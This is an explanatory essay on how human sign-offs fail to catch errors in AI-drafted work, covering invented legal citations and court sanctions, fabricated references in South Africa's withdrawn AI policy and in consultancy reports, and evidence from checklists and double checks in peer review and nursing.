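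Clinicians can less easily ignore a draft when an AI scribe writes the consultation note, because they need a note for every patient. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, included 141 who were using AI scribes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. While 41% corrected nearly every note, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor.

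The survey does not show what share of the errors these doctors caught. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes how to train doctors to review AI notes, points out that studies of AI scribes in use have mostly focused on time saved and the burden of paperwork, and have not measured whether doctors catch the errors.

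## Court filings with invented citations

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first widely known case of a lawyer filing invented citations. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York ruled on a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, lists ten invented cases for *Mata*. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had misled the court.

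The judge attached one of the invented cases to his opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, research services that lawyers use to check whether a case exists, both loaded the invented case's full text but removed it within a few days, according to the UNC Law Library.

### Counting the decisions

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether invented citations were a real problem. It held 116 cases in late May 2025 (Willison, 2025), 712 at the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

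Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal, so one entry can cover several filings and many invented cases. Charlotin generally includes a decision if it discusses AI use beyond a passing mention and finds or implies that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods. These can be invented cases, false quotations or misrepresented law. With some exceptions, an accusation by the opposing party is not enough.

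Many decisions in the database end with only a warning. By October 2026 it had 587 American entries involving lawyers. Vaquill counts 116 of these with a professional sanction and 158 in which someone had to pay; the median payment was $3,000.

People without a lawyer account for most of the American entries, 885 out of 1,492. They have to sign their filings too, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that they often cannot use commercial legal databases and may not know that AI can invent a case. Their failures therefore reveal little about how well a trained professional checks a draft. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by early October.

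The number of new decisions has since begun to fall. Robert gives worldwide figures of 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools.

The real fall is probably smaller, because he finds many decisions late. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, 944 of the 2,334 entries predate 2026, but the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025. He must have added more than 200 of these later, and the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

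Newer models have not always invented fewer citations either. Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025, to draft the same 92 legal documents, and looked up every citation. Around 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models did not exist or belonged to a different case. The rate fell to 1.2% with the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. At 6.6%, a document with 11 citations, about the average in the test, would contain 0.7 invented ones. The test did not cover later models, so improvements since late 2025 could still explain much of the fall in 2026.

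### The lawyers who get caught

Most of the American lawyers in these decisions work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50% were solo practices and 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer responsible represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

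Only 34 of the cases identified the AI tool. Half of those involved some version of ChatGPT, and six involved Westlaw's AI tools, so lawyers cannot rely on a specialist product to avoid the problem.

The figures do not show that small firms check less carefully, because Pfefferkorn could not measure what share of AI-drafted filings come from small firms. Large firms may catch more errors because they can pay someone to look up every citation, but they may also use AI less in court papers.

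Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts criticized one family lawyer in four cases within 30 days. Some signers evidently check almost nothing. An average detection rate for lawyers would not show this, much as the average for journal reviewers did not show that some found half of the errors and others found none.

### When several people miss the same citation

A June 2026 sanctions order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, describes a dispute over legal fees in which both sides cited invented cases. On each side, a lead lawyer from another state drafted the papers using AI, and both that lawyer and a local lawyer signed them. None of the four noticed the invented cases.

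Three filings contained six invented citations between them. Withers's lawyers did not point out the invented case in the City's brief when they answered its main motion, and their own response contained two more. The court discovered the problem when it tried to find the cases. All four lawyers learned that their filings contained invented citations when the judge ordered them to explain themselves.

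The local lawyers' signatures added no check on the citations. Withers's local lawyer discussed the drafts with her colleague but did not look up the cases. The City's local lawyer had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings he had not read, and he didn't know these were being filed. Neither knew the lead lawyer had used AI.

The City's lead lawyer was the one whose firm had a written policy requiring verification. The judge found that she also knew her research tool was not designed to cover Mississippi law.

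After the judge's order, Withers's local lawyer checked every citation in her side's filings. In filings the court had not listed, she found misrepresentations of law, a false quotation and another citation of one of the invented cases. She could have found these errors earlier, but she did not look up the citations until the order prompted her to.

Local lawyers may also have little time to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case from November 2026 in which the court discovered invented authorities in a brief from the previous year. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. Sparing him seems fair, but his signature gave very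 little protection to a court that relies on local lawyers as a safeguard.

In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) dealt with a similar series of missed checks. A new lawyer at a New York office used AI on a brief. Her senior colleague did not read the cases in it, and a local lawyer signed and filed it at the senior lawyer's request without checking it. Lawyers on the judge's staff found the invented material. The senior lawyer then fired the new one, who had used AI in at least two other cases. The judge criticised the senior lawyer for the firing because she had not explained her own failure to check.

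Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Judge Issues Public Admonition 12000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* (2026) describes a case in which a court imposed a $3,000 fine on each of the co-counsel who had signed the brief without reviewing it. One partner had assigned an associate to help and was on a family holiday when the brief was filed. The court did not sanction the associate, whose supervisors had put him in a difficult position.

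Larger firms with formal safeguards can also miss false citations. In a case involving the Chicago Housing Authority, a large firm filed a post-trial motion with fourteen misrepresentations of the law, according to the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. The opposing firm discovered the false citations, Bloomberg Government reports. The court ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500 towards the other side's fees. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case that the Mississippi judge cites, a lawyer failed to verify AI output although his firm had "internal controls designed to protect court filings from counterfeit citations".

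Judges have also put invented cases into their own orders. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over a pet dog. One side's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited them as real, and the trial judge adopted it. The side that drafted the order later appealed because of the invented cases. The appeal court agreed that relying on them was an error but refused relief because that side's own lawyer had submitted the order without verifying it.

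Belanger (2025) reports in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that an appeal court vacated a Georgia trial judge's order because the judge had sided with someone who seemed to have relied on AI-invented cases. It appears to be the first known ruling of its kind. Charlotin's database also includes a California judgment from May 2026 that an appeal court reversed, and it lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI.

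Opposing lawyers often find the invented cases, according to Bloomberg Government, and judges sometimes do. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look, because exposing an invented case weakens the other side's argument and the court may award fees to the side that exposed it. But they miss some. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award fees to the other side, who had apparently learned of the problem from the court. A Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked whether his opponent's cases existed.

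Extra signers may add so little here because, like a second audit reviewer, they may assume that someone before them has done the checking. An invented case looks the same to all of them until one tries to open it. Joe Patrice, who writes about the legal profession, told WYSU (2026) that even well-meaning people miss things when they were not involved in producing a draft. That applies to a brief written by a colleague as well as one written by an AI system.

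Someone eventually caught the error in all of these cases, so the cases show how a series of sign-offs can fail but not how often it does.

### Why the count gives no detection rate

Like other records of failures, the database omits errors that lawyers removed before filing and errors that nobody has noticed. It also omits errors that the other side noticed but the court never discussed in a decision.

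The estimated share of faulty drafts that lawyers catch varies widely with the assumptions made about the missing numbers. Suppose American lawyers drafted 100,000 briefs with AI in a year, 10,000 of the drafts contained an invented citation, and courts discussed 361 of these in their decisions. That is the number of American decisions involving lawyers that Vaquill found for 2026. If courts discussed half of the faulty briefs that lawyers filed, lawyers filed 722 and caught the problem in 93% of the faulty drafts. If courts discussed one in twenty, lawyers filed 7,220 and caught the problem in only 28%.

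Researchers have begun to estimate how many filings involve AI. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Multiplying a share like this by the number of complaints would give a first estimate of how many had AI help.

Researchers would need to take several more steps to turn that into a denominator for invented citations. Some of the 1% in 2023 may be false alarms by the detection software. A complaint, which opens a lawsuit by setting out the facts and claims, usually cites far fewer cases than a brief, so researchers would also need a sample of briefs. They would also have to include filings that people wrote themselves after using AI for research, which the software would probably not flag.

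Courts never see the drafts that lawyers review, so even a perfect count of AI-drafted briefs would not show how many errors the drafts contained before review. Law firms could measure this by saving each draft and comparing it with the filed version, or researchers could plant invented citations in a brief and ask lawyers to prepare it for filing.

The growth figures are hard to compare for the same reason. Between 2023 and 2026, flagged text in the sampled complaints grew about 18 times, while American decisions involving lawyers grew about 90 times. Lawyers may have become less careful as AI use spread, but opponents and judges have also learned to look for invented cases. The 90-fold figure is also unreliable because it starts from only four decisions.

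Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, all things considered. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) similarly notes that the 719 cases then in the database could be seen as a tiny share of American litigation. This is reassuring about court filings in general, but it doesn't show that lawyers usually catch the errors in AI drafts, since most filings may have contained no AI errors.

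### Whether penalties make signers more careful

After *Mata*, the software developer Simon Willison suspected that the story would spread and help "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. In May 2025, he called this naive, since the database listed 20 cases from that month alone.

Courts have responded with larger penalties. In April 2025, a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, Bloomberg Government reports. In December 2025, an Oregon court fined a lawyer $15,500, and Vaquill lists a total of more than $110,000, including fees, in one Oregon case. Liu and colleagues cite judges who concluded that milder sanctions had not deterred the conduct.

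Sanctions may have had an effect even though cases rose up to early 2026, because AI use was rising too. If 18 times as many filings involved AI and sanctions halved the chance of an invented citation getting through, the number of faulty filings would still be nine times as high. The fall later in 2026 doesn't prove that sanctions work, since better tools and delays in recording cases could also explain it.

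Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives a rough test of deterrence. Lawyers can lose their licence or their right to appear in a court, so if those penalties are a strong deterrent, lawyers' share of the cases should fall. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn found 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving people without one, so lawyers accounted for 42%. A year later, Vaquill found 587 and 885. Lawyers accounted for about 40% of the cases added in between.

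So the lawyers' share has barely changed. If fear of punishment had made lawyers much more careful, their share should have fallen more, unless something else offset the effect. For example, lawyers may have adopted AI faster than self-represented people did, or judges may have become more willing to name lawyers. The test is too crude to rule out a moderate effect.

More discouragingly, some lawyers file invented citations again after being caught. Withers's lead lawyer apologised to the Mississippi court in January 2026, and two months later filed invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the other side found six invented cases in a lawyer's opening brief. His reply acknowledged a serious error but included more invented cases, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations.

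Ward and Smith's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes the case of a lawyer at one of the largest American firms. An Alabama bankruptcy court told her that the cases she had cited did not support her claims, and she then filed a motion for reconsideration with still more false citations. The court revoked her permission to appear, and her firm paid more than $55,000 of the other side's fees.

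These lawyers are a biased sample, because it excludes anyone who became careful after a first warning. But each had just received a much clearer warning than a news story about someone else's fine. They may have believed the next draft was fine, or had too little time to check it. Either way, they did not open the cases they cited, despite the threat of a penalty.

The expected penalty may also be too low to change a busy lawyer's habits. A payment appears in 158 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, or 27%, with a median of $3,000. If courts discuss one in twenty faulty briefs in writing, the expected payment for filing one is about $40. This leaves out public embarrassment and the risk of suspension, which probably worry lawyers more. Catching more faulty briefs could do more than raising fines, since doubling the median to $6,000 would raise the expected payment to only about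 $80.

Courts also base part of the punishment on what the lawyer did after the error came to light. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit said much the same in June 2026 when it fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them for six months. This encourages honesty, which helps the court and the other side correct the damage, but it gives lawyers less reason to check before they sign.

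### Errors that a lookup does not expose

A signer can expose an invented case by looking it up. Liu and colleagues distinguish four other kinds of citation error. A citation may combine the name of one real case with the reference for another, or point to the wrong page. A quotation may contain words that are not in the judgment. A brief may cite a real case for something the court never decided.

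A signer who checks only that a case exists will miss real cases cited for the wrong point. According to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, such a citation passes a database check, and a quick skim may seem to confirm it because the case concerns a related area of law. To catch the error, the signer has to read the relevant part of the judgment and compare it with the sentence in the brief. For a long brief with dozens of authorities, that could take a day or more.

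Courts seem to catch false quotations and misrepresented law mainly when something else has already made them suspicious. Of the 50 most recent decisions listed in Charlotin's database at the end of May 2026, 42 involved something invented, usually a case. False quotations or misrepresented law appeared in 36 of the 50, but only six of those 36 decisions involved nothing invented.

This has two plausible explanations. Once a judge finds one invented case, somebody is likely to check the other citations and find more errors. Judges may also be reluctant to attribute a misstated holding to AI, because lawyers have always stretched the meaning of cases. A brief that misstates holdings but invents no cases is therefore less likely to enter the database. Either way, the database undercounts misstatements much more than inventions.

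The database is even less likely to include a brief because it omits the controlling case. Its categories cover fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented and outdated law, and such a brief may contain none of these. Even if the opponent points out the omission and wins the argument, the judge would have little reason to mention AI.

This affects how to interpret the fall in cases during 2026. The Fifth Circuit said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). AI tools that search a real legal database should invent fewer cases, but they can still misread the ones they find. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

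If such tools replace invented cases with misread ones, the number of recorded failures could fall while signers let through just as many errors. Misreadings would also take longer to check for, and a lawyer who has found that every citation in the last ten drafts exists may be less inclined to read the cases.

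## Policies and reports published with false sources

A government policy or a consultant's report, unlike a court filing, usually has no opponent with a reason to look up its sources, so false ones come to light only if a reader chooses to check. The best documented case is South Africa's draft national AI policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026. According to the news site Rest of World, this was the first time a government had pulled a document over AI-generated falsehoods.

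### South Africa's draft AI policy

Officials at the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies began work on the policy in 2024 and produced many versions. The department had staff responsible for quality assurance. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that the minister, Solly Malatsi, has said his office gave robust feedback from the first draft. Cabinet approved the policy for public comment at meetings on 25 March and 1 April 2026, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), and the department published it on 10 April.

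At least six of the 86-page document's 67 references were false. Several outsiders noticed within about two weeks. Tyronne McCrindle runs Article One, a group that promotes public participation in government, and had been asking the minister for more time to comment. In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, he recalls hearing that one of the listed journals did not exist. He then found six sources that seemed invented and told the minister. Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* dates a letter from his group to 24 April and the first press report to the next day.

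That press report was News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). Its journalists checked all 67 references by hand and asked journal editors about the suspicious ones. Johan Fourie, an economic historian, searched for three of them himself and with an AI tool, and found none. News24 could not determine whether every reference was real, so its count of six fictitious ones is a minimum. Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database of court decisions, also ran the policy through citation-checking software he had built. It flagged at least four citations, according to Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy*.

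The department first said the policy had "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect its substance. But on 26 April, 16 days after publication, Malatsi withdrew the policy and promised consequences for "those responsible for drafting and quality assurance". Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* reprints his statement in full.

### Why none of the approvals caught the references

Malatsi and his officials explained themselves to a parliamentary committee a month later. ITWeb reports that he admitted "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference" and that the department had no system for verifying AI-assisted work. In September he said more bluntly, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", which Whitehead (2026) used as a title.

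So the minister's office could comment at length on the policy's content without anyone opening a source. Cabinet presumably relied on the department, much as the local lawyers in the Mississippi case relied on their colleagues. More approvals of the same kind would not have helped, because no one was responsible for looking up the references.

At two minutes each, one person could have looked up all 67 references in about two and a quarter hours. Checking only ten at random would have given a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six false ones, and one invented article would have been reason enough to check the rest. The checker would have had to search for each article and not just the journal, because four of the five false references that News24 listed named real journals.

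How the references got into the policy is less clear. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest account of the hearing. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said two officials had used ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. She traced the false references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair pressed her, she would not confirm that the references had come from it, because the investigation was still open.

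The Chilean explanation is hard to reconcile with the references. Of the five News24 listed, four have "South Africa" in the title and the fifth has "Africa". They are unlikely to have come from a Chilean document unless an AI tool invented or altered them during translation or editing.

Malatsi put much of the blame on the failure to disclose the use of AI. Disclosure might have prompted somebody to check the references. But an official who copies false references from another organisation's document, as may have happened here, can truthfully declare that they used no AI. Looking up the references catches false ones whether or not the official used AI.

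The department suspended the two officials while it investigated. Committee members worried that the officials would become scapegoats for a document that had passed through several stages of approval. Malatsi conceded that the department had a problem with its systems as well as its people.

Within days, a second South African department, Home Affairs, had the same problem. Its white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which Cabinet had approved, listed apparently invented sources among its references. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1548* records the department's explanation that the text did not cite any of these references. If that is right, the white paper's argument did not depend on them. It may also help explain why they were missed, since a reader who checked only the citations in the text would not have come across them.

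### Reports from the World Bank and consulting firms

In March 2025 the World Bank published a report on obesity in South Asia. Three of its four authors worked for the bank. Muhammad Azam, a researcher in Lahore who has studied predatory journals, heard in a WhatsApp group that the report cited publications he knew to be suspect. He looked closer and found several problematic references. Journalists then checked 148 of the report's references to academic articles and found that 14 did not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*.

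They also looked for 32 of the report's 218 references to other material, such as policy documents and news articles, and could not find or verify at least 14. That is a much higher share, but some of the 14 may be real documents that have since moved or disappeared. The World Bank took the report down for review. It did not answer a question about how it reviews reports before publication.

Governments have also paid for reports with false sources. The audit and consulting firm Deloitte charged about US$290,000 for a 237-page study of Australia's welfare system, published in July 2025. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that a researcher noticed the study cited nonexistent papers and attributed words to a court judgment that did not contain them. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used an AI system, and it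 refunded part of the fee. The Australian Financial Review (2025) later reported 59 potentially inaccurate references, some of which may be human errors.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page health workforce plan, which it released in May 2025. Six months later The Independent, a local news outlet, reported that the plan cited made-up papers, some under the names of real researchers. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had never worked with three of her six supposed co-authors. Deloitte replied that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations and that the corrections did not affect the plan's findings.

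Institutions often respond in this way. The White House similarly blamed "formatting issues" for citations of nonexistent studies in a 2025 report on children's health. This response is more convincing when the findings don't depend on the false sources, because an author can then delete them without losing anything. But according to The Independent, Deloitte had used the made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. Findings that rest on a nonexistent study need new evidence, even if they turn out to be right.

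### Counts from a company that sells detection software

The figures for the other two consulting firms come from GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding false citations and promotes it in the same articles, so it has a commercial interest in reporting many of them. However, the Financial Times verified its findings on both firms, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* and the International Accounting Bulletin.

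GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines a KPMG report on how companies use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Only 5 of the KPMG report's 45 citations pointed accurately to a real source. Of the other 40, 28 had a garbled title, author or date for what seems to be a real source, and 12 were too vague for GPTZero to decide whether the source was real.

The claims attached to the citations were a more serious problem. GPTZero compared 33 of the sources with what KPMG had written about them, and judged that 12 supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. One citation for a railway's use of AI agents led to a press release from 2019, years before such products existed, and the "agents" in another source were people.

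Checking only whether each source existed would have missed much of this. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported KPMG's claim, while 11 of the garbled ones did. Four of the organisations in the report, including UBS and Britain's National Health Service, told the Financial Times that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). Any of them could presumably have corrected the description if KPMG had sent it to them before publication.

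PwC had a similar problem with unsupported claims. A later article in GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* series covers four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. Only four citations met GPTZero's definition of a fake, but many real sources did not contain what PwC attributed to them. One report put the number of public charging points for electric cars in China at 13 million, while the source it cited put it at 3.58 million. Another described four governments as users of a PwC product called Citizen Pulse, but none of the cited sources supported this.

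The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes the reports as designed to attract consulting work, so they may have had a lighter review than a report for a paying client. But the Deloitte cases suggest that having a paying client does little to prevent false sources.

### The cases compared

The table gives the time from publication until someone publicly exposed the errors. The KPMG dates come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

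| Document | Approvals it passed | Errors found | Who found them | Time before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Department, minister, Cabinet | At least 6 of 67 references invented | Campaign group, journalists, a researcher with his own software | 2 weeks |
| World Bank report on obesity | Not disclosed | 14 of 148 academic references invented | Academic, then journalists | At least 4 months |
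| Deloitte report for Australia | Unknown at Deloitte; the government accepted it | Invented papers and a false court quotation | Academic researcher | About 1 month |
| Deloitte report for Newfoundland and Labrador | Unknown at Deloitte; the government accepted it | Invented papers, no full count | Journalists | 6 months |
| KPMG report on AI agents | Unknown | 28 of 45 citations garbled, 12 undecidable | GPTZero | 7½ months |
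| Four PwC Middle East reports | Unknown | 4 fake citations, many unsupported claims | GPTZero | Up to 21 months |

How soon false sources are exposed probably depends more on the readers than on the errors. South Africa had invited the public to comment on its policy, so interested people were reading it closely. The World Bank's report had been downloaded only 133 times before it was taken down.

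Outsiders found the errors in every case in the table, but the table omits any errors that internal reviewers caught before publication. It also gives no failure rate, because South Africa's Cabinet, the World Bank and the consulting firms have approved many other documents, and nobody knows how many of those contain false sources. GPTZero's cases are especially unrepresentative because an automated search selected reports that looked suspicious.

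The shares of false references within each document are more reliable, though they cover only documents that had already attracted attention. About 9% of references were false in both the South African policy and the World Bank report. In a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, researchers found that 26 of 492 footnotes (5%) were wrong. Because most of the references are sound, a reader who checks two or three and finds no errors has learned little about the rest.

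### What the institutions changed

Newfoundland and Labrador changed its bidding terms. According to Rest of World, bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and the government may assess the risks at any point, with whatever tools it considers necessary. The power to assess risks is more useful than the disclosure rule if officials use it, because it lets them check a report themselves. A bidder's disclosure may be out of date by the time someone drafts the report's bibliography.

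South Africa's communications department drew up an internal framework for using AI and said in June 2026 that it was enforcing the framework, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The department also plans rules on disclosure and on checking AI output. Malatsi also appointed seven unpaid outside experts to advise on the new draft, including by assessing its evidence and references.

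The new draft has not appeared, so it is unknown whether these measures work. The department first aimed to publish it in January 2027. By late October, the earliest expected date was March, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. In November, officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft, according to Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026). Looking up the references would have taken a couple of hours and avoided a delay of at least eleven months.

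The firms mostly corrected or withdrew the documents. KPMG withdrew its report and began an investigation, and EY withdrew a report after GPTZero examined it. The Decoder reports that PwC said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", but updating citations would not fix a claim that no source supports.

Home Affairs responded most forcefully. It suspended two senior officials and promised to add AI checks and declarations to its approval process, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026). It also hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT became public. No results of that review are known. If the department publishes them, they could show what share of its approved documents contained invented sources, including documents no journalist had reason to look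 at. The earlier drafts would still be needed to work out how many invented sources officials had caught.

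## Changes in how people review

Nobody in South Africa's communications department had the job of looking up the AI policy's references. Attempts to improve review often focus on the reviewer, though changing the task has sometimes helped more. Journals have trained their reviewers, audit firms have used industry specialists, and regulators have required audit partners to be named. Of these, only the specialists caught many more errors, and only errors familiar from their own industry.

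### Narrowing the task

The largest improvement comes from beginners who did one small part of a journal reviewer's job. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019, *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*) recruited 119 researchers, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After online training, each assessed one manuscript with COBPeer, an online form that breaks eight parts of a reporting standard into specific points. The reviewer records whether the manuscript covers each point. The reviewer also checks whether the researchers switched the trial's main outcome, by comparing the manuscript with the public trial register.

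The journals' own reviewers, an average of 2.5 per manuscript, had already reviewed the same manuscripts in the usual way. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews assessed every manuscript and settled their disagreements to provide the correct answers. In the table, sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is the share of sound items that reviewers left unmarked.

| | Beginners with COBPeer | Usual reviewers |
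|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: sensitivity | 86% | 20% |
| Incomplete reporting: specificity | 61% | 77% |
| Switched outcome: sensitivity | 61% | 11% |
| Switched outcome: specificity | 77% | 98% |

The average manuscript had 3.5 faults among the nine items. A beginner found 3.0 of them and raised 2.0 false alarms, while the usual reviewers together found 0.7 and raised 1.1. The beginners' marks were still right more often (59%, against 38%). Since 39% of all the items were faulty, the usual reviewers would have been right about as often if they had commented on items at random.

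The comparison is not quite fair. The usual reviewers had many other things to judge, nobody had asked them to check these items, and some may have noticed a gap without mentioning it. The beginners knew they were in a study. But the measure being tested is giving someone a specific list and nothing else to do, and the difference is more than fourfold.

Most of the faults were omissions, and the form listed what the text should contain. A hospital could do the same for AI-drafted notes by having the doctor confirm allergies, current medicines and follow-up one at a time against the record. This is harder for a legal brief, since there is no standard list of the precedents a particular case needs.

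How well the form worked depended on the item. For trial registration, the beginners found 89% of the faults and wrongly marked only 5% of the manuscripts without one. For the reporting of harms, they found 97% of the faults but also marked 92% of the manuscripts that had reported harms adequately, so their marks barely separated inadequate reporting from adequate reporting. Checking registration only means looking for a registration number, whereas harms can be reported in more or less detail, and one missing point was enough to fail the whole item.

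Comparing a text with its source does not catch every error. The beginners were told to compare two specific texts and still missed 39% of the switched outcomes. In the training exercises, they had got only 52% to 59% of such comparisons right.

The form takes little effort to use. Chauvin and colleagues asked reviewers to spend no more than 30 minutes on a manuscript, though they did not time them. The reviewers needed no previous reviewing experience. The false alarms take up some more time for the author or a senior reviewer.

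Bamber and Ramsay's auditors did worse when they looked for only one type of error, so narrowing the task is probably not enough. COBPeer also gave reviewers precise instructions on what to look for, as did the question sets in Porter and Votta's inspections. A simulation with nurses suggests that such instructions can make a large difference. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, reports that nurses caught 15% of medicines meant for a different patient when their checklist had no prompt to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it did.

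### An independent second check

Hospitals have long had a second nurse check some medicines before a patient receives them. This check is simpler than reviewing a brief, because the nurse can compare the medicine with a written order, but it is one of the few kinds of double approval that researchers have tested in randomised trials.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) describes a trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses worked through two-hour simulations containing planted errors. In one condition a single nurse did the check, and in the other both nurses separately checked the patient, drug, dose and other details. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks 77.7%. A double check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

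Only experienced nurses benefited from a double check, which raised their detection rate from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. The less experienced nurses made less effort when they knew somebody else would check after them. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

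Two checkers who each caught 66.3% would together catch 89% if their misses were unrelated. The real pairs achieved about half of that improvement over a single checker. Some of the shortfall must come from the reduced effort, and some probably from errors that were hard for everyone.

The type of error also affects how much a second check catches. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), emergency and critical care nurses treated a simulated patient with sepsis. According to ISMP's summary, a double check raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a wrong dose only from 9% to 33%. Nurses could check the vial by reading its label, but had to calculate the dose from the patient's weight.

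ISMP also cites two pharmacy studies in which a double check caught 95% of errors, and calculates that this would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. That is a best case. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counted 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had gone over the incorrect step without recognising the mistake.

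Evidence from hospital wards is weaker still. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors or harm. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* summarises an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. That is 29% fewer errors, but a second nurse would have to check over 1,100 medicines to prevent one error. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

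One reason for the weak results is that many double checks are not independent. Only three of the studies in the systematic review reported whether and how they separated independent checks from those in which one nurse tells the other what to expect. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) points out that a completed entry in the record does not prove that the second nurse checked independently. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three quarters preferred to check together.

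ISMP defines a check as independent when each person does it without knowing the other's result. A nurse who holds up a syringe and says it contains five units of insulin has already told the colleague what to expect. A second lawyer who receives a brief already signed by the first is in much the same position.

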